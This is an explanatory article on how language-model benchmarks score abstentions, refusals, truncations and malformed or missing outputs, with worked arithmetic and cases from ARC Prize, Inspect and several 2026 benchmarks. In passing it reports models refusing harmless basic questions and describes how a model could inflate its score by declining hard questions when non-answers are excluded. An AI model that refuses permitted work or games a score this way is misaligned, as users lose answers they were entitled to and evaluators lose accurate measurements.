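# How to score abstentions, truncations and malformed outputs in model evaluations

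## What a non-answer is and how it enters a score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a procedure for marking a model's replies. Researchers, companies and governments use the scores, usually given as a single percentage, to compare models and follow progress. This percentage rests on the assumption that every reply is right or wrong, but some replies are neither. A model may write that it does not know, run out of room in the middle of its reasoning, or put its answer where the marking software cannot find it. A server may return nothing. Each of these is a non-answer, which is a response or missing response that contains no answer the scorer can mark right or wrong.

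Non-answers are often rare overall but unevenly spread across models, so the same scoring rule can barely change one model's score and greatly change another's. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, records 860 failed generations among the 36,227 responses of its larger run, or about 2.4 percent. Ministral Reasoning produced 757 of them, while twelve models had none. In *ManagerBench* (2025), where models must choose between two courses of action marked A and B, a Gemini model gave neither letter in 0.20 percent of cases, and a version of it with bounded thinking gave neither in 44.51 percent.

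| Kind of non-answer | What happens | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | The model declines because it is unsure or thinks the question has no answer | In the text of a complete reply |
| Refusal | The model, or a safety filter in front of it, declines on grounds of policy | Before or during generation, or in the text |
| Truncation | A token, time or step limit ends the output before an answer appears | During generation |
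| Empty reply | The model finishes normally but returns no text | At the end of generation |
| Malformed output | The output may hold an answer, in a form the scorer cannot read | At extraction |
| Infrastructure error | A server, network, container or piece of test software fails | At any step |
| Grader failure | A grader model returns no readable verdict | At marking |

### From prompt to mark

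The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students that AI developers also use as a test. Its first problem in 2025 asks for the sum of all number bases *b* above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In the solution given in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1*, the two numbers are written as *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. Since 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, *b* + 7 must divide 56. That leaves *b* = 21 and *b* = 49, which sum to 70. Under the rules in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems*, a human contestant's score is the number of correct answers, so a blank and a wrong answer both earn zero.

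For *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on recent contest problems, including this one, and published their whole procedure. Their software sends each problem with an instruction to put the final answer in a box, using a standard command in the typesetting language LaTeX. The request can fail on its way through the API (application programming interface) that connects the software to a hosted model.

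*Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports rate-limit errors, empty replies and requests that ran past a ten-minute timeout when the group accessed the same open models through different hosting companies. Tests of agents, in which a model runs commands inside a sealed software environment, have more components that can fail. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble, so the score excluded the other 23.

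If the request goes through, the model produces tokens (words or parts of words) one at a time until it finishes or reaches a limit. The token budget is the most tokens it may produce on one question, including reasoning. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the testing company Artificial Analysis sets the budget at 16,384 tokens for models that do not reason at length before answering, and at the maximum the developer permits for models that do.

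A token budget cuts off more replies from a model that writes more. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, set no cap and recorded the lengths. On a set of hard olympiad problems, 5% of GPT-5.4's exchanges were longer than 20,779 tokens, including the question, and 5% of GPT-5.5's were longer than 8,751. A budget of 10,000 tokens would have truncated more than 5% of GPT-5.4's replies and fewer than 5% of GPT-5.5's.

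The API returns the text with a stop reason, a label for why generation ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the documentation for its Claude models, lists separate labels for a normal finish, a reply that reached the token budget, a reply that filled the model's context window (the total length it can handle) and a refusal. The API returns a safety filter's refusal as a successful response, not a server error, so test software that checks only for errors will miss it. After a refusal, the tester may send the question to a second model, called a fallback.

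Stop reasons do not identify every non-answer. Claude sometimes returns two or three tokens with no content and a normal stop reason, and Epoch AI found that some hosting companies returned replies that broke off well before the limit it had set. Balunovic and colleagues therefore flag suspiciously short outputs for a person to inspect, and may rerun a model through another provider if it often returns them. Checking stop reasons also misses abstentions, because "I don't know" is a complete reply that ends normally.

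Next the extractor, a rule or program that finds the final answer, searches the output for the box. If a model works out the right bases but ends with "so the sum is 70", unboxed, its output is malformed under that rule. A character-by-character comparison would reject even a boxed 70, because Art of Problem Solving prints the answer as 070, in the contest's three-digit style. Balunovic and colleagues convert the boxed text into a symbolic expression and test whether it equals the reference answer. They also inspect by hand the cases where the correct answer appears in the reasoning but the extractor missed it.

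Simpler extractors can fail to find an answer in many replies. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested pattern-matching rules on replies to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The rules found no answer in 1.3 percent of replies from the largest Gemma-3 model tested, which has 27 billion parameters, and in 47.4 percent of replies from a Llama-3 model with 3 billion.

The next step is to mark the answer. A rule is enough for the AIME problem, but Balunovic and colleagues also use a grader model, a language model that judges whether two answers mean the same, and read the reply themselves when the rule and the grader model disagree. Questions with free-text answers usually need a grader model from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presents a test of short factual questions whose answers are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player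 scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the correct answer is Wout Weghorst. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, but a reply that names Weghorst and tentatively adds a second player counts as incorrect rather than not attempted.

Telling an abstention from a refusal can be harder. A test tool from NVIDIA labels a reply a refusal if it contains phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". A model may also use these phrases to say that it does not know the answer.

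A grader can also fail, even though the model under test may have answered well. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects grader models, one grader declined to judge a quarter of the items on relevance, while another given identical prompts declined none. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), leaves a question out of the score if the grader's verdict is unreadable, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*. If testers use a panel of graders, a grade needs votes from more than half of the whole panel, according to UK AISI's *Model graded*, so a few unreadable votes can leave an answer unmarked.

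The last step is averaging, where even a few non-answers can matter. Balunovic and colleagues draw four replies for each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, so each of the 120 replies is worth 0.83 percentage points. GPT-5 led with 95.0 percent and GLM 4.5 followed with 93.3, a gap of two replies. If two of GPT-5's correct replies had been truncated and counted as errors, the models would have tied.

UK AISI gives an example with four questions: one answered correctly, one answered incorrectly, one on which the scoring code crashed, and one for which the grader's verdict was unreadable. Inspect leaves the last two out of the denominator and reports an accuracy of 0.5. Counting all four would give 0.25. When Inspect averages over repeated runs, it also converts the "no answer" label to zero by default, so the score alone no longer shows whether the model gave a wrong answer or none at all.

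### Coverage and two kinds of accuracy

Suppose a benchmark has *N* questions and a model gets *R* right and *W* wrong. The remaining *N* − *R* − *W* are non-answers. Three measures describe the result:

- coverage, the share of questions for which there is an answer to mark: (*R* + *W*) / *N*
- accuracy when answered: *R* / (*R* + *W*)
- overall accuracy, with non-answers counted as wrong: *R* / *N*

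Multiplying the first two cancels the term *R* + *W* and leaves *R* / *N*. Hence

overall accuracy = coverage × accuracy when answered.

Metric names vary. UK AISI's *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* reports the proportion correct, the proportion not attempted (one minus coverage, if abstentions are the only non-answers) and the proportion correct among attempted questions.

It follows from the identity that overall accuracy can never exceed coverage, the share of questions the model attempts. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* records that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 percent of the 1,000 questions in Epoch AI's run of the benchmark, a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's SimpleQA. The model's overall accuracy therefore could not have exceeded 18 percent, even if it answered every other question correctly.

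The identity also determines when two models rank differently on overall accuracy and accuracy when answered. Model A trails model B on overall accuracy but leads on accuracy when answered if A's accuracy when answered is higher than B's by a factor smaller than B's coverage divided by A's. When coverage is nearly equal, this can happen only if the models' accuracies when answered are also nearly equal. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, Xu and Wu could read an answer in 98.5 percent of GPT-5.5's replies and 98.8 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Sol leads by 1.4 points in overall accuracy and 1.2 in accuracy when answered, so either figure could be used to compare them.

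### One hundred questions, two models

Two invented models, A and B, take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 62 right and 18 wrong, and runs out of tokens on 20. Model B gets 66 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 4. Coverage, the share of questions answered, is 80 percent for A and 96 percent for B.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count non-answers as wrong | 62 | 66 | B |
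| Leave non-answers out | 77.5% | 68.8% | A |
| Subtract one point per wrong answer, none per non-answer | 44 | 36 | A |
| Rerun A's truncated questions with more tokens; 8 come out right | 70 | 66 | A |

The identity holds in both cases: 0.80 × 0.775 = 0.62 for A, and 0.96 × 0.6875 = 0.66 for B. A's accuracy when answered is 1.13 times B's, but B's coverage is 1.2 times A's, so B scores higher overall.

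A's lead under three of the four rules is not evidence that it is the better model, because each rule favours it for a different reason. Leaving out the truncated questions gives A the same percentage as assuming it would have got 15.5 of the 20 right, its usual rate. In the rerun, it got 8 right. Questions that exhaust a token budget may well be harder than the rest, and if so, the assumption is too generous. The error penalty, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, favours A because its 20 truncations score zero, as abstentions do. This advantage has little to do with caution, since A did not choose to abstain on those questions.

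Which model leads after the rerun depends on how many more questions A gets right. If A had gotten 3 right instead of 8, B would have stayed ahead by a point. Without a rerun, a tester knows only that A's score with enough tokens would be between 62 and 82, assuming that the answers already given would not change.

B's four abstentions, by contrast, are finished replies, so more tokens probably wouldn't change them. A tester who wants answers to those questions has to change the prompt. Epoch AI did this in August 2026, when it began telling models on SimpleQA Verified that the test was a guessing game without penalties, and the average rate of declining fell from 15 percent to under 1 percent. The new scores measure how well models guess when asked to, which is not quite what the old scores measured.

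### Four positions

Testers can count every non-answer as wrong. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, does this so that all models have the same denominator. They can leave non-answers out, as *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) does with empty, refused and unreadable replies, which made up only 71 of its 102,048 cases. They can retry or repair the run until there is an answer to mark, as Artificial Analysis does with up to 30 attempts after an API failure. Or they can give abstention its own score, as Artificial Analysis does in its knowledge test AA-Omniscience, where wrong answers lose points and abstentions do not.

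Many testers combine these methods, choosing one for each kind of non-answer. Xu and Wu retry API errors until they succeed but count refusals, truncations and format failures as wrong. UK AISI keeps a model's unreadable, refused or empty output in the denominator but excludes the grader's unreadable verdicts. Both sort cases by what caused the failure. This works well for a server outage but less well for a truncation, because the model's long output and the tester's limit both contribute to it.

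People choose different scoring rules because they disagree about what a score should measure. Someone measuring what a model knows has reason to keep server faults out of the score and to treat an admission of ignorance differently from a false statement. For someone measuring what the model can do given enough room, a truncated run is an unfinished measurement, and the natural response is to run it again with a larger budget. But a user who needed an answer and received half a derivation got nothing of use. Xu and Wu reason similarly that for software that has to read a model's replies, an unreadable reply is as much a failure as a wrong one.

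The same organisation may need more than one of these measures. When Epoch AI compared hosting companies, it retried each question up to three times and then scored any remaining API error as a failure, because it was partly testing reliability. For the model scores on its public benchmarking hub, it instead clears all errors before reporting a number, except in pathological cases.

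## The case for counting every non-answer as wrong

The strictest rule gives a point for a right answer and nothing for any other outcome. *JMed48k*, the Japanese medical benchmark, describes this rule in unusual detail. It tests 21 models on questions from the national licensing exams of eleven professions. A question counts as wrong if the model declines to answer, the extractor cannot match the reply to an option, the server fails or times out, or no result survives in the run's files or backups.

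Proponents of counting every non-answer as wrong want to keep the denominator the same for every model and to stop models from raising their apparent accuracy by declining hard questions. They argue that a licensing exam measures correct answers, and a model that declines has not given one.

Testers can drop bad questions and still use a fixed denominator. The researchers dropped 93 questions because the ministry that runs the exams had withdrawn them or had not published a single usable answer. They dropped them for every model, so all the scores still cover the same 12,484 questions.

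### What a fixed denominator prevents

Suppose a model gets 50 of 60 easy questions right and 10 of 40 hard ones, for a score of 60 percent. If it declines the hard questions, its score rises to 83 percent when the tester leaves them out and falls to 50 percent when the tester counts them as wrong. When testers leave non-answers out, a model gains on average by skipping any question on which its chance of being right is lower than its accuracy on the rest. When they count non-answers as wrong, skipping a question can never raise the score.

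Excluding unanswered questions can raise a model's score even when the model does not skip hard questions deliberately. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), a report on a fast decision-making model, compares how the same systems perform when shown the whole state of a simulated environment and when shown only part of it. Nearly all the unanswered questions came from the whole-state condition, and their number grew with the size of the map. Scoring only the answered questions would therefore have hidden part of the difficulty that the comparison was measuring. Unfinished questions also tend to be harder in general. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), the science questions that specially trained models failed to finish were also harder for the original model.

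Another way to keep the comparison fair is to score models only on the questions they all answered. *JudgeSense* does this for grader models that sometimes refuse, and also reports a figure that counts every refusal against the grader. But the shared set can only shrink as testers add models, and one model with many non-answers can remove questions for all the others. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy that leaves out unreadable replies, avoids a similar problem by keeping one model off its leaderboard because 67 of its 284 replies were empty. Counting those empty replies as wrong would have kept the model on the leaderboard, with a score of at most 76 percent. Whether this would have been fair depends on why the replies were empty.

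### What the user received

Another argument for the strict rule, which does not depend on comparisons, is that a user who gets no usable answer has been let down. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. A model's main score is the estimated chance that it answers all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct replies. Refusals, truncations, empty replies and errors in the test software all score zero.

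Claude Opus 5.5 refused in only 1.6 percent of runs, but the refusals lowered its score from 67.4 to 63.0 percent because a single missing reply makes a whole family count as failed. Kelly and colleagues counted the refusals as failures because they think models should not refuse harmless, basic questions. This seems right for a measure of reliability, since someone who depends on a model for routine work has to deal with each missing answer, whatever caused it.

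A non-answer may be less harmful than a wrong answer, even for the kind of software that Xu and Wu have in mind. A program can often detect an unreadable reply and ask again, whereas a wrong answer in the right format passes unnoticed.

The strict rule also combines abilities that some people would rather measure separately. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification dataset, counts a reply as an error if the researchers cannot read one of sixteen category names in it. This happened on 9 of 38,377 documents with gpt-oss-20b and on 2,771 with Mistral 7B. Removing the unreadable replies raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points on each of three prompts. The researchers call strict scoring the conservative choice, but add that it "conflates classification accuracy with instruction-following". The combined figure is what a company needs if it wants to sort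 its mail automatically, but not what a researcher needs to learn whether Mistral can tell one type of document from another.

### Inspect's narrower rule

Inspect counts only the model's own failures against it, not crashes or unreadable grader verdicts. UK AISI regards the grader as part of the measuring instrument, so its failures are not evidence about the model under test. Refusals count even if they come from the provider's content filter. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, the run continues by default after a refusal, and Inspect scores whatever the model produced.

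Besides 1/2 and 1/4, the institute's four-question example has a third possible result.

| Question | Inspect's usual treatment | Crash scored on partial work | Everything counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash | left out | 0 | 0 |
| Unreadable grader verdict | left out | left out | 0 |
| **Accuracy** | **1/2** | **1/3** | **1/4** |

The figure of 1/3 applies if the crash happens while the model is still working, the tester has switched on an option to score its unfinished work, and the scorer marks that work incorrect. The option is meant for tests where a crash is a meaningful result, such as tests of agents that use tools, and it takes effect only after any retries have failed.

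By default, Inspect stops the whole run at the first error, so a crash leaves questions out of the score only if the tester has chosen to tolerate errors. An unreadable verdict from the grader does not stop the run, so if the grader fails on five questions for one model and none for another, the two scores cover different sets of questions. Inspect's rule is fairer to the model than the strict rule, but the denominator is no longer entirely fixed.

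Inspect has two labels for a score of zero. "Incorrect" means the model gave a wrong or unusable answer, and "no answer" means it gave nothing to grade, as with an empty reply or a detected refusal. The labels would show how much of a low score came from missing answers if every scorer used them this way. However, six of the built-in text scorers label an empty reply "incorrect" and record the missing response only as the reason, according to UK AISI's documentation.

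Averaging over repeated runs then removes the label. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* assigns 1 to a correct answer, 0.5 to a partly correct one, and 0 to both "incorrect" and "no answer", so one correct answer and three empty replies average to 0.25, the same as one correct answer and three incorrect ones. The average leaves out unreadable grader verdicts, so a question with one correct run and one unreadable verdict averages to 1.0, and the summary lists it as scored. The individual run records keep the original labels, and testers can count them with a metric that Inspect applies before averaging.

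### A truthful "I don't know"

Both the strict rule and Inspect's rule give "I don't know" the same zero as a confident wrong answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes this scoring in four widely used benchmarks, including the knowledge test MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K. None of the four gives credit for declining to answer, so their scores don't distinguish a sensible abstention from a failure. The rule also rewards guessing, because a guess is sometimes right.

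*JMed48k* directly tests how the rule affects abstentions. The researchers gave models 2,579 questions with images, then the same questions without them, and used the drop in accuracy to measure how much the images had helped. Without the images, GPT-5 mini declined to answer 20.3 percent of the questions and GPT-5 declined 11.2 percent, giving reasons such as the figure being missing. The strict rule counts these replies as wrong, even though the figure was in fact missing. The researchers also calculated the drop in two other ways, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which almost never declined, as a comparison.

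| Treatment of declined questions | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 23.1 points | 22.9 points | 20.4 points |
| Leave out | 12.2 | 17.0 | 20.4 |
| Score as guesses | 18.1 | 20.1 | 20.4 |

The last row is based on a follow-up in which the researchers told the GPT-5 models to guess on questions they had declined. GPT-5 mini got 24.5 percent right, and chance would give about 20. At that rate, guesses on a fifth of the questions would have added about 5 points to its accuracy without images and reduced the drop from 23.1 to 18.1. Under the strict rule, GPT-5 mini appears to gain more from images than any of the other 19 models. It comes third if its declined questions are scored as guesses, and sixth if they are left out.

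The researchers keep the strict figure as their main result and call it the most conservative, although they accept that the alternatives better represent how the models use images. The label "conservative" is doubtful here because counting abstentions as wrong lowers a single score but can inflate the difference between two scores if most of the abstentions affect only one of them.

Defenders of the strict rule can reply that it measured accuracy well. The forced guesses were close to chance, so GPT-5 mini could not reliably answer most of the questions it declined, and a zero records that correctly. Human candidates also get a zero for a blank, and testers can report the abstention rate next to the score. This reply is good if everyone treats the score only as a count of correct answers, but weaker if readers take it as a sign of trustworthiness or developers train models on the benchmark.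 *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes training on GSM8K in which any reply without a matching number earns nothing, so the model gains nothing by declining.

### Server faults and disputed faults

The strict rule also counts a provider's timeout against the model. This can be defended when such faults are rare, as they were for Kelly and colleagues, who found errors in the test software or its connections in only 5 of 58,752 runs. Faults are sometimes more common, as OpenAI's 23 missing SWE-bench problems show. For a model that solves 70 percent of the other 477, counting the 23 as wrong would lower the score by 3.2 points.

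A better defence is that testers should fix the test infrastructure before they apply the rule. The Terminal-Bench developers did much of this for version 4.0 of their agent test. They gave every task an eight-hour time limit, and set memory and processor limits by first running the tasks with far more of both than they needed. The strongest models now rarely or never run out of time, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or outputs that exceed the token limit. In a test like this, the strict rule would count few server faults as model failures.

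Inspect's rule avoids penalizing the model for these faults only if someone can tell what caused each failure. This can be hard with timeouts, since a model that reasons for too long and a server that responds too slowly can produce the same timeout. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), a study of which models suit which queries, treats a timeout as an infrastructure failure, retries it up to three times, then leaves the question out of that model's score. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) also reruns errors and timeouts up to three times, but then records the answer as incorrect, and it attributes many of these failures to the complexity of the questions. Each team may be right about its own runs. The tester's settings also affect how often models time out. The Leipzig researchers ran three models below maximum effort because the models otherwise timed out too often.

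The strict rule doesn't require testers to decide what was at fault for a non-answer, which helps when the logs are unclear or the tester has an interest in the result. Testers who prefer to assign fault can still limit their discretion. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* fixed its scoring rules before running the 14 models it reports on, and whenever an infrastructure failure removes a question, it shows the denominators with and without that question.

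Testers can also check whether how they score non-answers affects the conclusion. Kelly and colleagues recalculated their scores with every refusal, truncation and software error counted as correct. Only three pairs of neighbouring models changed places, because 95 percent of the failures were ordinary wrong answers. With so few non-answers, the simplicity of the strict rule is a good reason to use it. In the *JMed48k* image test, however, which model appears to gain most from images depends on how abstentions are scored.

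## The case for leaving non-answers out, and when it misleads

When a server times out, the tester learns nothing about whether the model could have answered the question. Counting the timeout as wrong means assuming the model would have failed. If timeouts happen at random and the model normally gets 80 percent of questions right, that assumption is false four times out of five. Leaving the question out avoids this assumption, because the score is then based only on answers the model gave.

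*AusClinBench* has a written policy for calls that return nothing because of a rate limit, connection fault or timeout. It records them separately as errors, never as wrong answers. Inspect leaves out unreadable grader verdicts for a similar reason.

But leaving questions out also assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest.

### What must be true of the missing questions

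Statisticians classify missing data by what makes an item go missing. Applied to a benchmark, their terms mean the following:

- *Missing completely at random*: the chance that an answer is missing has nothing to do with the question or with how the model would have answered it. A server that drops one request in forty, whatever the request, leaves gaps of this kind.
- *Missing at random*: the chance depends on something the tester has recorded, such as the length of the prompt. Among questions with prompts of the same length, it has nothing to do with whether the model would have been right.
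- *Missing not at random*: even among questions that look alike in the tester's records, the missing answers would have been wrong more often, or less often, than the others. This happens if a model runs past a time limit mainly on problems it cannot solve.

Some algebra shows when exclusion gives the right score. Let *c* be coverage, *a* the accuracy when answered, and *m* the share of the missing questions that the model would have got right. With nothing missing, the model would have scored *ca* + (1 − *c*)*m*. A tester who leaves non-answers out reports *a*, so the error is

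*a* − [*ca* + (1 − *c*)*m*] = (1 − *c*)(*a* − *m*).

If any answers are missing, the error is zero only when *m* equals *a*, meaning that the questions with missing answers are as hard for that model as the ones it answered. When they are harder, excluding them overstates the score, and the error grows with the share of missing answers.

Counting non-answers as wrong gives *ca*, which is too low by (1 − *c*)*m*. Exclusion is therefore closer to the truth whenever *m* is more than half of *a*. In the invented example of 100 questions, model A got the truncated questions right at about half its usual rate, so the two rules were about equally wrong. Compared with A's score after the rerun, exclusion was 7.5 points too high and the strict rule was 8 points too low.

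Simple exclusion can mislead even when answers are missing at random. If a server times out on long prompts and long prompts are harder, dropping the timed-out prompts raises the score. The tester can correct for this by calculating accuracy separately for long and short prompts, then weighting each result by that group's share of the full test. When answers are missing not at random, corrections like this are not enough, because the tester cannot work out *m* from the answers that arrived.

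### The ARC Prize test of o3 and o4-mini

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes a case in which the missing questions were probably much harder than the rest. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that designs reasoning puzzles, called ARC-AGI, to be easy for people and hard for AI. In April 2025 it tested OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models at low, medium and high reasoning settings, using 100 tasks from the first version of the puzzles and 120 from the harder second version.

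The tests went fairly smoothly at the low and medium settings. On the first version, o3 scored 41 percent at low and 53 percent at medium, and o4-mini scored 21 percent and about 42 percent. The medium run of o3 returned 93 of the 100 answers, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong.

At the high setting, most requests timed out or returned no response. o3 returned answers to 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82 percent of those right. o4-mini returned 29 and got 89 percent of those right. Counting only these tasks would have put o4-mini ahead of o3 and at more than double its own medium-setting score. It would also have put o3 close to the 76 and 88 percent that o3-preview, a different model using far more computing power, had scored the previous December.

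ARC Prize found signs that the returned tasks were not a fair sample. Answers that came back early were right more often than late ones, and wrong answers tended to use more tokens, so the tasks that never came back were probably harder still. Models at weaker settings had also tended to fail those same tasks. ARC Prize published the figures for openness, said they should not be reported as results, and kept both high runs off its leaderboard.

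On the second version of the puzzles, o4-mini at high reasoning effort returned answers to only 11 of 120 tasks and got two right. That is 18 percent accuracy on the tasks it returned, when no complete run had reached 3 percent. If the missing tasks are counted as wrong, its score is 1.7 percent, slightly below the 2.3 percent that o4-mini scored at medium.

ARC Prize's usual rule would not have worked well either. According to the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, when a model could not produce all its outputs, ARC Prize marked the remaining tasks incorrect. Under that rule, o3 would have scored about 30 percent at high reasoning effort, well below its 41 percent at low, and readers might have concluded that more reasoning made the model worse. ARC Prize in effect used the strict rule when a few answers were missing and gave no score when most were. This seems sensible, though a tester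 who does this should set the minimum coverage in advance. Otherwise it is too easy to withhold a score because it is disappointing.

### Worst-case and best-case bounds

A tester who does not want to guess *m* can calculate the score at both extremes. If a model gets *R* of *N* questions right and *M* answers are missing, its complete score must lie between *R*/*N*, where every missing answer would have been wrong, and (*R* + *M*)/*N*, where every one would have been right. The distance between the bounds is the share of missing answers, *M*/*N*.

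| Run, first version of ARC-AGI | Returned | Accuracy when answered | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium | 93 of 100 | 57% | 53% | 60% |
| o3, high | 37 of 100 | 82% | about 30% | about 93% |
| o4-mini, high | 29 of 100 | 89% | about 26% | about 97% |

One model is certain to rank above another only if its lowest possible score is above the other's highest. So o3 at medium ranks above o3 at low and o4-mini at medium, whatever would have happened on its seven missing tasks. The bounds show only that both high runs beat o4-mini at low, which scored 21 percent. They do not show whether o3 did better at high than at medium, or better than o4-mini at high.

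To match the 53 percent it scored at medium, o3 at high would have needed to solve about 23 of its 63 missing tasks, or 37 percent. It solved 82 percent of the tasks it returned. The evidence that the missing tasks were harder is a reason not to assume the same rate for them, but it is still quite possible that the high setting was better.

This evidence can also narrow the range. If the missing tasks were at least as hard for o3 as the returned ones, the range for its score at high shrinks from 30–93 percent to 30–82 percent. ARC Prize likewise treated the 82 percent as a limit when it described the high results as, at best, an upper bound.

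These bounds account only for the missing answers. With 100 tasks, a score of 53 percent has a standard error of about 5 points even when no answers are missing, so the uncertainty in o3's score at medium is wider than the seven points between its bounds.

### Blank and invalid replies in later benchmarks

*WirelessMathBench-XL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 800 problems from the mathematics of wireless communication. A preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro returned 196 empty replies and got 89.6 percent of the other 604 problems right. A preview of Gemini 3 Flash returned 350 empty replies and got 89.3 percent of the rest right.

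Leaving the blanks out would have put the Pro preview level with GPT-4.1-mini, which was third among the five frontier models in the main table. Counting them as wrong would have given it about 68 percent, nearly 19 points below the lowest of the five. Between counting every blank as wrong and counting every blank as correct, the Pro preview's score ranges from 68 to 92 percent and the Flash preview's from 50 to 94. The leading model, GPT-5-mini, scored 91.25, so either preview could have been first or last in that group.

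Li and colleagues attributed the blanks to the API. When a model uses up its token budget, the API normally gives "length" as the stop reason, but here the stop reason was empty too. They left both models out of the main table and reported their accuracy on answered problems just to explain the omission. This was the cautious choice, because blanks caused by an API fault may still be spread unevenly across easy and hard problems. For instance, a connection might fail more often during long replies, and harder problems tend to need longer replies. The other models' results on the same 196 problems could help check this without new runs.

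Excluding non-answers sometimes changes the order of models that differ by less than a point. In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, Li and Huang (2026) tested six models on 2,492 four-option questions about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling based on a person's time of birth. They counted empty, malformed and multiple answers as wrong, and also calculated scores without them. The table adds two calculations from their figures. One gives each invalid answer a quarter of a point, the expected value of a random guess, and the other gives the bounds.

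| Model | Invalid answers | Counted as wrong | Left out | Scored as guesses | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 4.98% | 75.6 | 79.5 | 76.8 | 75.6–80.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.24% | 75.1 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 75.1–75.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 5.98% | 74.8 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 74.8–80.8 |

Each treatment gives a different order. Qwen is third when invalid answers count as wrong, first when they are left out, and second when they count as guesses. The only ranking that holds under every treatment is Kimi above GLM, since Kimi's lowest possible score is slightly above GLM's highest. The bounds leave Qwen and GLM unranked, which is too cautious here, because Qwen would pass GLM if just 7 of its 149 invalid answers were correct, and random guessing would get about 37 right.

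Of the 306 invalid answers, 258 were on questions that ask the model to interpret a particular birth chart. These questions make up only 42 percent of the test, and all six models did worse on them than on questions about the rules. Dropping invalid answers therefore leaves Kimi and Qwen with an easier mix of questions than GLM.

Li and Huang give accuracy on valid answers separately for rule and chart questions, so we can apply the correction for answers missing at random. Kimi got 86.34 percent of its valid answers right on rules and 68.77 percent on charts. Weighting these by each kind of question's share of the full test gives 79.0 percent instead of 79.5, and the same calculation for Qwen gives 79.2 instead of 79.6. The easier mix of questions explains only about half a point of a rise of four or five points. We don't know whether the chart questions that produced invalid answers were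 harder than other chart questions.

Li and Huang do not treat the scores that exclude invalid answers as a replacement ranking, partly because those scores depend on which requests got through the commercial gateways they used. The order also deserves little weight, because paired statistical tests on the original set of 3,000 questions, from which they drew the 2,492, showed no reliable difference among the top three.

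In *AusClinBench*, by contrast, leaving non-answers out hardly matters. Apart from one question withdrawn from part of the test because of an error in its source text, only 10 of nearly 8,000 results were missing. Counting unreadable replies as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5 from 82.2 to 81.0 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 74.3 to 73.7. Fable 5 would keep its place and Sonnet 5.5 would drop level with GPT-5.6 Luna, but the margin of error on each score is about six or seven points either way. *EHR-BENCH* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of recruitment tasks in Chinese, omits empty replies on several tasks, but only two results were missing across twelve models and twelve tasks, both refusals by MiniMax-M3.

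The gap between the two scoring rules equals the accuracy on answered questions multiplied by the share of missing answers. It is 1.2 points for Fable 5 and 22 points for the Gemini 3.1 Pro preview. A reader who knows a model's coverage can therefore tell whether the choice of rule matters much.

### Questions that pupils do not reach

School testing has long had a similar problem. PISA, the OECD's international test of fifteen-year-olds, distinguishes omitted questions, which a pupil skips before answering a later one, from not-reached questions, which come after the last one the pupil answers. PISA counts omitted questions as wrong. Until 2015 it also counted not-reached questions as wrong when estimating a pupil's ability, but since then it has treated them as if the pupil had never been given them.

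The old rule gives pupils who fill in random answers as time runs out an advantage over more honest pupils with the same knowledge who leave blanks. The new rule removes that advantage, but it also stops penalizing pupils who work slowly, so people who think speed is part of the ability being tested can reasonably object.

The new rule in effect scores pupils on different sets of questions, which makes the percentage correct a poor measure. According to the OECD's *PISA 2015 Technical Report Chapter 9 Scaling PISA Data*, total scores on different test forms are comparable only under very strong assumptions, such as that the forms are perfectly parallel. PISA instead uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability while allowing for the difficulty of each question. A benchmark that drops a model's unanswered questions and reports a plain percentage does not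 adjust for difficulty.

The dispute seems to matter little for PISA's country comparisons. FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA fundamentally flawed because of the scaling methodology used* (2019) compares OECD countries' results with not-reached questions excluded and with them marked incorrect, and also tests other changes to the calculation. Almost all the changes made very little difference. This is less reassuring for language model comparisons, where one or two models often produce most of the non-answers.

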